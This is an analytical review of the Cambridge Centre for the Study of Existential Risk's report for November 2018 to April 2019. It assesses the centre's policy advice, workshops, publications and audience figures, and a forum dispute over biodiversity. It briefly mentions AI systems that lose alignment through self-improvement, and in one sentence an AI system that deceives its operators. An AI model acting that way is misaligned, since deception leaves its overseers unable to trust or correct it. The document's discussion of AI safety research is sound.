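# CSER's Six-Month Report for November 2018 to April 2019

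## CSER and its half-yearly reports up to April 2019

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the centre in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page. The EA Forum is the online discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

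By 2018 CSER had divided its research into four areas: Global Catastrophic Biological Risks, which includes pandemics and the misuse of biotechnology; Extreme Risks and the Global Environment, which includes climate change and biodiversity loss; Risks from Artificial Intelligence; and Managing Extreme Technological Risks. The last was also the name of a research project that included horizon-scanning, the organised search for emerging dangers. On AI, CSER shared staff and projects with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge centre that had grown out of CSER in 2016.

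CSER's staff wrote regular reports on their work for the centre's Management Board, whose chair in 2019 was the economist Partha Dasgupta. Haydn Belfield then posted a public version on the EA Forum. According to his profile there, he had been a Research Associate and Academic Project Manager at CSER since January 2017. The forum's archive shows that he posted the report for November 2018 to April 2019 on 1 May 2019, at 15:34 UTC. The report partly covers his own work, since two of the pieces of policy advice it lists carry his name.

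Belfield's post invited effective altruists to subscribe to the newsletter but gave no other reason for sharing a board paper with them. He probably did so because many people in the movement care about existential risk, and some give money to reduce it. CSER told its board that in June 2018 Belfield and his colleague Shahar Avin met "collaborators and donors" in San Francisco and led workshops at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's conference. The EA Forum also carries a yearly survey of AI safety organisations, which a writer using the name Larks compiles for donors. A public report helps such readers judge the centre, although this one contained no financial figures.

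CSER published a quarterly report in April 2017 (CSER, 2017) and half-yearly reports in 2018 and 2019, then switched to four-month reports after September 2019.

### The two reports of 2018

The May 2018 report covers November 2017 to May 2018. In its public summary, CSER listed seventeen papers, a book, three workshops, four public lectures and its second Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, held in April 2018. It claimed worldwide press coverage for publications on environmental governance, the malicious use of AI and new developments in bioengineering. It also highlighted the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers from several parties. CSER claimed only a supporting role in the group, which is consistent with its own account of the launch. Cambridge students created the group in October 2017, after researching how other countries'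 political systems represent future generations, and later ran its secretariat. The MP Daniel Zeichner chaired it, and CSER counted seventeen other MPs and peers, including Rees, at the launch on 22 January 2018.

The report for May to October 2018 is much more detailed. CSER reported twelve papers, a special issue of a journal and five expert workshops, one of them a series in Singapore with a unit of the country's prime minister's office. The parliamentary group held two events, on failures of the electricity supply and on AI safety. Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to direct the centre, spoke at the chip designer Arm. Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, discussed climate change on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, and Rees published a book on existential risk, *On the Future*. The overview also lists two new postdoctoral researchers and "continued success in fundraising", without giving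 sums. The staff section introduces three researchers, but CSER was still waiting for the third, Asaf Tzachor, to join.

### What the April 2019 report contains

The April 2019 report follows the same structure. It begins with an overview, followed by sections on policy, academic and industry work, public engagement, staff and visitors, workshops and public events, upcoming activities, and publications. It reuses much of the October report's framing prose, including the description of the centre and the policy section's introductory paragraph.

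CSER picked out eight highlights:

- a book of essays called *Extremes*, seven papers and a special issue of a journal
- meetings with policymakers and industry leaders
- Dasgupta's appointment to lead a British government review of the economics of biodiversity
- advice to American, UN and EU bodies
- expert workshops, including one that drew more than twenty papers on AI safety
- new research staff and visitors
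- a report on business school rankings
- media coverage and an art exhibition, *Ground Zero Earth*

The entries under these headings vary widely in importance. Of the ten items in the policy section, three concern written advice to public bodies. Four others record meetings that researchers attended: a forum in Dubai, two invitation-only gatherings on deterrence and on biological threats, UN talks on autonomous and biological weapons, and a continuing series of conversations with British civil servants. Attendance is easy to verify but is very weak evidence of effect. The section on academic and industry work leans towards AI but also covers other subjects. Catherine Rhodes, who worked on the governance of biotechnology, met groups in Washington concerned with catastrophic biological risk, and Lalitha Sundaram was helping South African groups to develop cheap tests for viruses.

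The two new postdoctoral researchers, Ellen Quigley and Jess Whittlestone, already had ties to Cambridge. Quigley, a former CSER affiliate, studied how large investors could respond to climate change and biodiversity loss, and a centre at the university's business school paid part of her costs. Whittlestone worked on AI ethics and policy and held her post at CFI. Several of the visitors came from government, including Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, and Rumtin Sepasspour, a foreign policy adviser in the office of the Australian prime minister.

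The business school item is the only highlight outside AI and biodiversity for which CSER claimed a definite result. Quigley and a co-author argued that the rankings lean on measures such as graduates' salaries and give too little weight to what the schools teach. She presented their report at events in Davos and Shanghai, and four days later, CSER wrote, the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its method. According to the overview, the report contributed to reviews by "the two leading business school rankers", but CSER named only the *Financial Times*. A newspaper that announces a complete review so quickly has probably been considering one for some time, so the report may have made little difference. CSER claimed only a contribution, and a letter to the newspaper from two dozen business leaders may also have helped.

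### Audience figures

CSER gave its audience figures in both reports, and three of them allow a direct comparison.

| Audience | October 2018 | April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter subscribers | 6,394 | 6,602 | +208 (3%) |
| Twitter followers | 5,184 | 6,343 | +1,159 (22%) |
| Facebook followers | 2,049 | 2,208 | +159 (8%) |

Most of the growth was on Twitter. The newsletter figure looks better in the report than it does here because CSER compared it with the 4,863 subscribers it had in October 2016. The list grew by about 60 people a month from then until the October 2018 report, and by about 40 a month over the following five months. Growth then recovered, and by September 2019 CSER had 6,942 newsletter subscribers, 7,842 Twitter followers and 2,537 Facebook followers.

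CSER's website figures can't be compared directly between reports because each covers a different length of time. CSER reported 53,726 visitors between the launch of its new site in August 2017 and October 2018, 14,000 over the 90 days before its April 2019 report, and 11,243 over two months in its September 2019 report. The monthly averages for the first two periods are roughly 3,600 and 4,700, but this difference doesn't establish that traffic rose by about 30%. If "visitors" means different people, someone who looked at the site once every three months would count once in the long total but again in each new 90-day total, so the longer period would have a lower monthly average even if traffic were flat. This wouldn't apply if "visitors" means visits, but CSER did not define the word. A single busy spell also affects a three-month average far more than a fifteen-month one.

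All of these numbers are far smaller than the reach of the press. In the copy of the April report on its website, CSER reported over 1.5 million views for its researchers' BBC articles on the collapse of civilisations and the biggest threats to humanity.

### Events announced and events held

CSER ended each report with a list of the events it was planning, so the next report can be used to check whether they took place. The table tracks the workshops and other events announced in October 2018 and April 2019, except the conference planned for April 2020.

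| Event | October 2018 | April 2019 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic security workshops | November and January | Took place | |
| SafeAI 2019 workshop | January | Took place | |
| *Ground Zero Earth* exhibition | February and March | Took place | |
| Cost-benefit analysis of technological risk | Spring | 6–7 June, new title | Took place |
| MIT-IBM workshop | Spring | Summer | No mention |
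| Security and dual-use workshop | Summer | Summer | Probably took place in July, new title |
| Decision theory and AI workshop | Summer | 26–27 August | Took place |
| *Biological Extinction* symposium | Summer | Summer or autumn | No mention |
| Horizon-scanning workshop | Autumn | Autumn | Planned for 9 October |
| Local government and climate | | 21 May | Probably took place, new title |
| Panel on extreme risks | | 26 June | Took place |

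Every event for which CSER had given a month in October 2018 went ahead. The epistemic security workshops, which CSER ran with the Alan Turing Institute, dealt with propaganda and information campaigns in an age of machine learning. SafeAI 2019 was part of a large AI conference. Yasmine Rix, a CSER affiliate, brought together five artists for the exhibition, which was held in a university building. A reader of the October post had asked what CSER hoped to gain from art that it could not get from publications. In the April report, CSER wrote that the exhibition "engaged academics and the public in our research" and mentioned BBC radio coverage, but gave no attendance figure, which does little to answer the question.

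The plans for spring were delayed. Beard's workshop on cost-benefit analysis is not listed in April under that name, but he was by then due to lead one in June called Evaluating Extreme Technological Risks, which is very likely the same event. Philosophers and economists met there to discuss how to evaluate such risks. The MIT-IBM workshop was part of a series on intelligence in animals and machines that CFI was organising with MIT and IBM's joint laboratory. It moved from spring to summer, and CSER did not mention it in September. CFI may have held it without CSER taking credit.

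All four events that had firm dates as of April 2019 seem to have gone ahead, one of them apparently under a new name. CSER had announced "Local Government Climate Futures" for 21 May, and in September it reported that it had been a partner in a Zero Carbon Futures Symposium that day, with local councils taking part. The planned workshop on dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, also seems to have taken place. Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting researcher, was to lead it. In July he led a meeting of about forty practitioners on the governance of biosecurity, which CSER described elsewhere in the same report as a workshop on dual-use research. The *Biological Extinction* symposium was to accompany a book that Dasgupta had edited. The book came out, but CSER did not mention the symposium in September, so it is unclear whether it took place.

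In October 2018 CSER promised to hold "at least six public lectures each year". The April report listed none, and the heading of its events list had changed from "Public Lectures" to "Public Events". In September CSER reported one lecture, given by the philosopher Onora O'Neill in July, and announced three more for the rest of 2019, which would bring the year's total to four.

CSER also did much that it had not announced. Between April and September its staff organised a workshop on trust in AI between China and the West, launched a biosecurity initiative at the House of Lords and held a meeting on catastrophic climate change with two British think tanks. The April and September reports overlap, so adding up their activities would count some twice. Both include two workshops from the first week of April 2019, one on ethics in mathematics and one on trust in AI development, as well as the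 exhibition.

### Errors in the text

The April report has several minor slips. Its title gives the period as six months, November to April, but the overview describes progress "over the last five months". The author probably counted from the previous report, which was posted on the EA Forum on 30 November 2018, five months before this one. The list of contents also doesn't match the headings in the body. For example, it includes "Policy and Industry Engagement", while the body has "Policy Engagement" and groups industry with academic work. The list is identical to the one in the October report, so somebody evidently reused the old file without updating the list.

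The wrong date CSER gave for an event on pandemics is more likely to mislead. CSER wrote that the parliamentary group had held *Global Pandemics: Is the UK Prepared?* in November 2019, six months after the report appeared, but the event took place on Tuesday 27 November 2018. The APPG for Future Generations' *Bio-Technologies and Pandemics* page gives the correct date, as does *Global Pandemics* (2018), an advance notice from CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre. CSER's own write-up of 18 January, *APPG Future Generations* (2019), also gives 27 November and places the event in Portcullis House, a parliamentary building in London. The wrong year appears in both the Forum post and the copy on CSER's website.

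Even the film that closed the exhibition has two titles, *Rise of the Machines* in April and *Ghost in the Machine* in September.

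## AI policy and safety work, and what came of it

Much of CSER's advice on AI in this period drew on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states could misuse AI over the following five years. Avin was its joint lead author and Belfield was a co-author, alongside other experts from universities and industry. Many of its recommendations came from computer security, a field with established ways of finding and reporting weaknesses.

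Avin often presented this work in the six months before October 2018. CSER listed talks to the UK Cabinet Office, an American national laboratory, the Dutch embassy and a Stockholm workshop on AI and nuclear risk. He also contributed to an ethics framework for AI start-ups at Digital Catapult, a government-funded British innovation centre. The framework was meant to reach companies while they were young and easier to influence, but CSER named no company that had used it.

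CSER's boldest claim in October was about AI for Good, a series of UN summits. A joint team from CSER and CFI ran the track on trust in AI, one of four at the May 2018 summit, and CSER wrote that this had let it "directly shape" which topics policymakers discussed. That claim is reasonable, since whoever runs a track chooses its topics. CSER also wrote that the team had helped to set the agenda for the next year, which is harder to check.

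By April 2019, CSER had shifted the emphasis of its AI policy work to written advice for public bodies, some of which were drafting their own documents. This makes CSER's influence easier to test, because readers can compare the drafts with the final versions.

### The EU's ethics guidelines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published that December, listed ten requirements for "trustworthy AI" and methods for meeting them. The group took comments until 1 February 2019 and asked specifically for methods it had missed.

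In *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Avin and Belfield supplied about fifteen, mostly from the *Malicious Use* report. They also asked the group to keep robustness (withstanding errors and attacks) and safety (not harming people or the environment) as separate requirements. They argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it had both.

Several of their methods were standard practice in computer security. In red teaming, experts attack an organisation's systems to find weak points before an enemy does. Responsible disclosure means privately telling the affected parties about a flaw so that they can fix it before it becomes public. Other proposals would have placed a greater burden on developers or governments. Developers could assess the risks of sensitive research before publishing it, and chips could have built-in features to restrict access or help auditors.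 Avin and Belfield also suggested that it might sometimes be right to monitor AI's inputs, such as hardware, talent, code and data, much as inspectors monitor fissile material.

The group published its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. On some points they moved towards the advice, and on others they did not.

| Advice | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robustness and safety separate | Separate, in a list of ten | Merged, in a list of seven |
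| Use red teaming | "Adversarial test and bounty hunting" | Red teams and bug bounties, both by name |
| Protect whistleblowers | A question about whether employees can report problems | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Prevent malicious use | A passage on hacking, with no reference to the *Malicious Use* report | A new sentence on abuse by malicious actors, and a footnote citing the report |
| Assess risks before publishing research | Absent | Absent |
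| Monitor hardware, talent, code and data | Absent | Absent |

The footnote is the best evidence for CSER's claim. It refers readers to the *Malicious Use* report for possible security measures, and the draft had no such reference in that passage. The other changes are weaker evidence because the draft already recommended adversarial testing and many people outside CSER were arguing for whistleblower protection. The group also received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, so other respondents may have asked for the same changes.

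Jaan Tallinn, CSER's co-founder, was one of the group's 52 members, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, so he could have suggested the footnote himself. The submission probably still made a difference to that passage, because he was also a member when the group wrote the draft, which did not cite the report.

In the April report, CSER wrote that the advice had "helped influence" the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe". The claim of influence is reasonable, but the claim about behaviour was premature, since the guidelines were about three weeks old when Belfield posted the report. In September CSER wrote more cautiously that the guidelines "reflected" the advice and were "likely to affect" policy and corporate behaviour, but its list of highlights still included "influencing the EU AI ethics guidelines".

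The guidelines lasted longer than most sets of AI principles. Organisations tested the accompanying checklist from June to December 2019, and the group issued a revised version in July 2020. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cites the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Act also obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Such testing, often called red teaming, was already common at the leading AI companies by then, so there is little reason to credit that obligation to a submission from Cambridge.

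For a centre devoted to existential risk, the most important change may have been the loss of most of the draft's section on longer-term concerns. These included AI that could repeatedly improve itself without supervision and lose its alignment with human values. The AI HLEG described the section as "highly controversial" among its members and asked for views on it. Avin and Belfield's methods dealt mainly with misuse and security, and offered little support for the section. The final version, which does not mention existential risk, kept only a general paragraph about "hypothetical" long-term concerns. It moved artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks) to a footnote saying that many people considered such scenarios unrealistic.

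CSER therefore seems to have gained a citation and perhaps some wording on security. These may be useful in themselves, and in 2019 a divided committee was much easier to persuade about misuse than about runaway AI. But neither is very close to the centre's main purpose.

### Advice to the UN, the US and the UK

Luke Kemp, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer advised the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that also studied existential risk. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma chaired the panel, which covered much more than AI. The advisers proposed three possible institutions: a body to coordinate international law on AI, an intergovernmental panel to track the technology and its effects, and a UN research organisation to develop AI in the public interest.

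The panel chose five of more than 150 submissions, including this one, to feature at a "virtual town hall". Unlike most items in the report, this distinction involved a judgement by somebody outside CSER. It shows that the panel or its staff thought the submission worth discussing, but not that they agreed with it. CSER was right to write only that the advice "may influence" policymakers.

The panel's final report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, came out in June 2019. It recommended that people be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems, that humans remain accountable for them, and that machines not make life-and-death decisions. The panel also offered three models for cooperation on digital technology in general, including an expanded Internet Governance Forum, but it did not recommend any of the three AI bodies.

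In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which resembles the intergovernmental panel proposed in the submission. The UN would very likely have created a scientific panel without CSER, because France and Canada had announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018 and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was an obvious model.

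Sam Weiss Evans advised the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, on its review of controls on emerging technologies, but CSER reported no result. Researchers also advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Britain's national advisory body on AI. The September report mentions a one-day workshop with that body on subjects including foresight and misinformation.

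CSER's researchers also joined several larger efforts in which their own contribution is hard to isolate. Some contributed to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document on AI ethics from the engineering association IEEE that involved thousands of experts over three years. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped draft project proposals for the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups. He and Avin gave keynotes at the Beneficial AI conference in Puerto Rico, where, CSER wrote, participants were "shaping the agenda of the AI risk community for the next two years". The two earlier conferences in the series had produced a research agenda and the Asilomar AI Principles, but CSER named no comparable result from the third.

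### SafeAI 2019

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues from other institutions organised this workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It published twenty-odd papers.

In the section on workshops, CSER wrote that the event "encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on AI safety". In the overview, it wrote that it had helped to "encourage leading machine learning researchers to produce over 20 AI safety papers". The second claim is considerably stronger, because it suggests that the workshop caused people to do the research.

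There is little reason to believe that the workshop caused most of its twenty papers to be written. Researchers usually send a workshop work that is finished or nearly finished, and many of these papers would have appeared elsewhere. A deadline can still prompt somebody to write up a neglected result, and a safety workshop at a mainstream conference can make the subject look more respectable to people deciding what to work on. To measure these effects, CSER would have needed to ask contributors what they would have done otherwise, or to check how many had never published on safety before, but it reported neither.

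The weaker claim has more support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Hernández-Orallo helped organise another safety workshop in August 2019 at IJCAI, a second major AI conference. CSER reported that they were back at AAAI in New York in February 2020. Conferences don't keep accepting workshops that nobody wants to attend, so CSER was helping to maintain a regular outlet for this research. Other organisers shared the work, so a fair estimate of CSER's counterfactual impact (the difference it made compared with what would have happened anyway) would have to divide the credit.

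### The workshop on trust in AI development

On 5 and 6 April 2019, Avin co-led a workshop on how AI developers could earn the trust of outsiders. The participants surveyed existing ways of doing this and worked on a research agenda for new ones. The workshop probably led to more than any other AI item in the April report.

A year later Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Avin, Belfield and more than fifty others published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In an appendix they trace the project to an expert workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. This is almost certainly the same workshop, since the month, the subject and Avin's role all match. According to CSER, Belfield spent a month that summer at "a leading AI company in San Francisco", working on a "multistakeholder report". CSER didn't name the company or the report, but they were probably OpenAI and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

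By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies followed them. Brundage and his co-authors proposed ten mechanisms to make companies' claims easier to verify. Four concerned institutions: third-party audits, red teaming, payments to people who find bias or safety problems, and shared records of incidents. Three concerned software: audit trails, research on interpreting how models work, and machine learning that protects private data. The last three were secure hardware, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics so that they could test companies' claims themselves.

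Red teaming, secure hardware and techniques for protecting privacy had also been in Avin and Belfield's submission to the EU. CSER's researchers were developing one set of ideas and taking it to any audience that would listen. This is a sensible way to do policy research, but a reader who counts each submission, workshop and paper as a separate achievement will overestimate how much new thinking there was.

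Several of the ten mechanisms later became common at AI companies, especially red teaming. The 2020 report may have helped, since employees of the companies wrote part of it and could argue for the proposals at work. But most of its ideas were already in use in other industries, and commercial and political pressure on the companies grew much stronger after 2022. The workshop's direct result is the report itself, for which CSER shares credit with OpenAI and about thirty other organisations.

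### Epistemic security

The workshops with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also led to a publication, though it took longer. Elizabeth Seger, Avin and colleagues published *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies* in 2020, with co-authors from the Turing Institute and the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

Seger and her co-authors used "epistemic security" to mean a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and judge reliable information. Besides propaganda, they considered well-meaning people who spread errors, competition for limited attention, and communities that stop listening to outsiders. A country may have the knowledge to deal with a crisis but fail to act because its citizens cannot agree on what is true. The 2020 pandemic provided a fairly good example while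 the report was being finished.

The phrase "epistemic security" was still in use in 2025, years after the workshops, when the British think tank Demos, where Seger had gone to work, published *Epistemic Security 2029*. The report applied the idea to the supply of information in the UK. This is evidence that the research programme lasted, helped by Seger taking it with her. It is harder to say whether it has made any government better at handling false information.

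### The scenario exercises

Avin's scenario exercises grew fastest. Participants play people in companies and governments and act out how AI might develop. CSER reported "over a dozen" exercises by April 2019, with some participants from leading AI laboratories, and Avin ran another simulation at the Augmented Intelligence Summit in March. CSER reported over thirty by September, which implies that he ran nearly one a week between April and September.

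Ross Gruetzemacher, a visiting researcher in the summer of 2019, made what CSER called a substantial contribution to developing the exercise. He and Avin also co-wrote a paper, which Gruetzemacher presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society in early 2020. By October 2019 the exercise had been named *Intelligence Rising*. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay later took over running it, and CSER's own AI work eventually moved to a joint programme with CFI.

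In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues reported on 43 games played over four years. They found that races between the players tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation between states. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because the leading team in AI could lose its advantage if a rival stole its technology.

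These findings are plausible, but they come from the people who designed and ran the game. The facilitators chose the rules, decided which technologies the players could develop and judged the results of the players' actions. If races usually end badly in *Intelligence Rising*, this may partly reflect what its designers already believed about races. The paper also relies on the facilitators' observations and has no control group, so it is better evidence of how people play than of how governments and companies would behave.

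CSER wrote that Avin wanted to "explore the realm of possibilities" and to educate participants about the challenges ahead, which are more modest aims than prediction. Role-play suits them well, because a player who has to choose between safety and speed while a competitor catches up will probably remember it better than a lecture. The obvious test would be to ask participants a year or two later whether the game had changed any decision they made at work. Until somebody does that, the exercise can be judged only by demand, which the number of games shows was strong.

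## Publications, and the dispute over biodiversity

CSER's policy advice leaned towards AI, but its publications covered subjects as different as population ethics, nuclear weapons and animal feed. Some readers thought this range was too wide for a centre that studies existential risk. They disagreed most sharply with CSER's staff about biodiversity.

### How much CSER published

CSER began each report with its highlights, which included a count of new publications.

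| Report | Papers | Books | Special issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 17 | 1 | |
| October 2018 | 12 | 1, by Rees | 1, with fifteen papers |
| April 2019 | 7 | 1 | 1, with ten papers |
| September 2019 | 7 | 2, by Dasgupta | |

The number of papers fell by more than half between May 2018 and April 2019, but the comparison is rough. The 2018 reports each cover about six months and the 2019 reports about five, which explains only a little of the fall. The total also depends on what a centre counts, because including every paper its researchers worked on gives a far higher number than including only those its staff led. In April CSER left out an editorial by Rhodes and a colleague but included a climate paper on which Luke Kemp was the last of five authors.

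The paper counts are also small enough for one or two people to change them. Avin or Beard wrote or co-wrote five of the seven papers in the April report, so a slow half-year for either would have noticeably lowered the total.

The special issues reflect CSER's role as an organiser more than its own research. Adrian Currie, then a CSER researcher, edited the fifteen-paper issue of the journal *Futures*, but CSER's researchers wrote only three of the papers. Many of the others came from the centre's 2016 conference. Rhodes and Olle Häggström edited the second issue, for the journal *Foresight*, and its ten papers came out of a 2017 research programme in Gothenburg.

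In October 2018 CSER promised four books for early 2019. Only *Extremes*, a collection based on a Cambridge lecture series, met that date, launching in March. Dasgupta's *Biological Extinction* and *Time and the Generations*, a book on population ethics, had both come out by September. The fourth, *Fukushima and the Law*, was still forthcoming in April, and CSER did not include it among its highlights in September.

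### The seven papers in the April report

Three of the seven papers were on AI, two on moral philosophy, one on climate and one on how to fund science.

Beard wrote both philosophy papers. One concerns the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit had suggested avoiding this conclusion by giving the best things in life absolute priority over lesser goods. Beard replied that this isn't enough, because a life can contain some of the best things and still be barely worth living if it contains enough suffering. In the second paper, Beard asks what is unfair about being born to badly off parents.

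The climate paper estimated how much emissions from the EU, the US and China would affect future heat extremes. In *Mavericks and lotteries*, Avin reviewed the case for awarding some research grants by lottery to encourage unusual ideas. These are respectable subjects, but the connection between some of them and existential risk is not obvious.

The AI papers are closer to the centre's purpose. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, by Stephen Cave, the head of CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, criticised the division of the subject into two camps, one worried about present problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other about more distant ones, including AI that people can no longer control. The paper argued that the problems are connected, since how people handle today's systems affects what comes later, and distant problems eventually become urgent.

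Oliver Habryka, who ran the online forum LessWrong, objected that the paper's long-term examples were really near-term ones, and Larks agreed. If widespread job loss counts as a long-term problem, for example, it is easy to find links between the two camps. It is much harder to show that work on biased algorithms will help anybody control a system more capable than people. The objection weakens the paper's examples more than its conclusion, because some research serves both camps. Methods for understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions are useful whether the worry is an unfair loan refusal or a system that deceives its operators.

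The divide remained in 2026, though researchers more often described it as one between AI ethics and AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and harms that had already appeared, while the safety papers dealt mostly with risks that more capable systems might bring. Both sets raised concerns about transparency, the reproducibility of research and weak governance.

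Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommended that the two sides work on these shared problems without first agreeing on values or merging into one community. This is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed seven years earlier, and is probably the most practical version of their idea. But an abstract is weak evidence of common ground, because two researchers can both call for transparency and want quite different things.

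The second AI paper, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, made the shortlist for the best paper prize at SafeAI 2019. José Hernández-Orallo, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote it because nobody had surveyed the features of AI systems in general to see which ones affect safety. Researchers usually studied one safety problem in one type of system, such as whether someone can interrupt a system that learns from rewards.

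The paper first sorts the features already known to be relevant to safety into those inside the system, those concerning the environment's effect on the system, and those concerning the system's effect on its environment. It then lists features that might turn out to matter, such as how a system interacts with others, how people supervise it, whether it can be modified and what motivates it. Such a list can reveal neglected problems and help developers choose safer designs, but it does not establish how much each feature matters, which a developer would also need to know.

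In the third paper, *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, Avin compared ways of thinking about where AI might lead, including fiction, games, expert analysis, polls and workshops. He wrote that none of them can reliably predict the future, but that they can make surprises less likely and give people a shared language for discussing what they want. He thought realistic role-play using good data was especially promising and neglected. Avin was already running such exercises, so the paper is partly an argument for his own method. Larks found his account of each method's advantages and drawbacks generally accurate.

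### Larks's verdict and CSER's reply

Larks compared the published work of AI safety organisations with their budgets. In earlier surveys Larks had criticised CSER for publishing too little. Larks was less critical in the 2018 survey because CSER had published more than before, and accepted that earlier work might only now be coming out. But Larks called CSER's choice of topics "somewhat eclectic" and worried that this made the centre less effective.

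Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the delay was real. CSER's first postdoctoral researcher had started in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016, so their first papers were finished during 2017 and then had to go through peer review. He and other leaders had also spent much of 2016 and 2017 setting up CFI. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), the centre grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, which supports his dates.

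He also listed fourteen publications from the period that Larks had not covered. They answer the complaint about quantity but strengthen the one about focus, because they include papers on waterbird conservation, high-yield farming, invasive species and the evolution of animal brains. CSER's researchers were often co-authors, so this work may have taken little of the centre's time, but in that case it is also weak evidence of the centre's productivity.

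Ó hÉigeartaigh expected output to be higher still in 2019, but it appears to have fallen. CSER counted 29 papers in its two reports of 2018 and 14 in the two of 2019, though the 2019 reports omit the last months of the year. Staff changes probably explain part of the fall. Currie, who wrote several of the 2018 papers, left in September 2018, and Tatsuya Amano, who co-authored much of the work on wildlife, was due to leave the following January.

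In 2019 Larks repeated the worry about the range of topics. Larks liked some of the philosophy, including Beard's paper on the Repugnant Conclusion, but was sceptical of Ellen Quigley's argument that investors who own shares across the whole economy have a financial reason to push companies to pollute less. Larks pointed out that such investors might gain more by encouraging companies to raise prices together.

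Larks wrote for donors interested in AI, focused on papers, and set climate change aside because it already received plenty of attention. CSER was bound to do badly by that standard, since much of its effort went into policy and other risks. Larks admitted being unsure how to value the policy work. The verdict is therefore useful for choosing between AI safety organisations, but it is a poor measure of CSER's overall value.

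### The argument over biodiversity

The same complaint about focus appeared under the April report on the EA Forum. A reader asked what Dasgupta's review of the economics of biodiversity, one of CSER's highlights, had to do with existential risk.

Belfield answered that biodiversity loss and the "catastrophic ecosystem shifts" associated with it contribute to existential risk, and that the review might influence policy in Britain and abroad. He added links, including one to a paper by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza in the special issue of *Futures*.

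The main critic was a commenter whom CSER's staff addressed as John, probably John Halstead, whose paper on solar geoengineering had appeared in the same special issue. He asked how biodiversity loss would create an existential risk, how large the risk was, and whether 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, should be sending people into conservation science. He thought the risk was negligible and gave three reasons.

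He began with the Eocene, a warm period tens of millions of years ago. The world then had thousands fewer genera (groups of related species) than it has today, and at current extinction rates it would take at least 200 years to fall back to that level. Yet many new species emerged in the Eocene, so he asked why a similar world should be uninhabitable for humans, who are far more numerous and adaptable. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects biodiversity loss to kill everybody. It is much weaker against concerns about the collapse of civilisation, which CSER also counts as an existential risk, because the survival of Eocene mammals doesn't show that farms could still feed billions of people.

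He next argued that ecosystems rarely seem to collapse abruptly under pressure, and that damage usually builds up gradually, which gives people time to notice and correct it. This was his best argument, because Belfield's answer relied on sudden shifts. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that the evidence for such shifts was very limited. He wrote that a CSER project was reviewing it but had struggled to find enough in the literature.

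The critic also argued that people depend mainly on their local ecosystems. Polynesian settlers wiped out many species in Hawaii with almost no effect on people elsewhere, and other regions can learn from such mistakes. This argument is reasonable for damage confined to one place, but less reassuring if the same pressure, such as a changing climate, affects many farming regions at once.

He then cited CSER's own source against it. Kareiva and Carranza had written that the evidence on species loss did "not point to substantial existential risks". Most of it came from small experiments in which plants grew less well as species disappeared, or from fisheries whose catches became less steady. The number of species in a place often stays the same, because new species replace those that vanish. Kareiva and Carranza thought that losing 90% of the world's species might be apocalyptic, but nobody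 was predicting a loss on that scale. They could not see how civilisation would end even if half of all species died out.

Belfield had claimed only that biodiversity loss was a contributor, so the passage does not strictly contradict him. It is still a strange paper to cite in support, because Kareiva and Carranza's two paragraphs on the question, though too brief to settle it, weigh against his claim.

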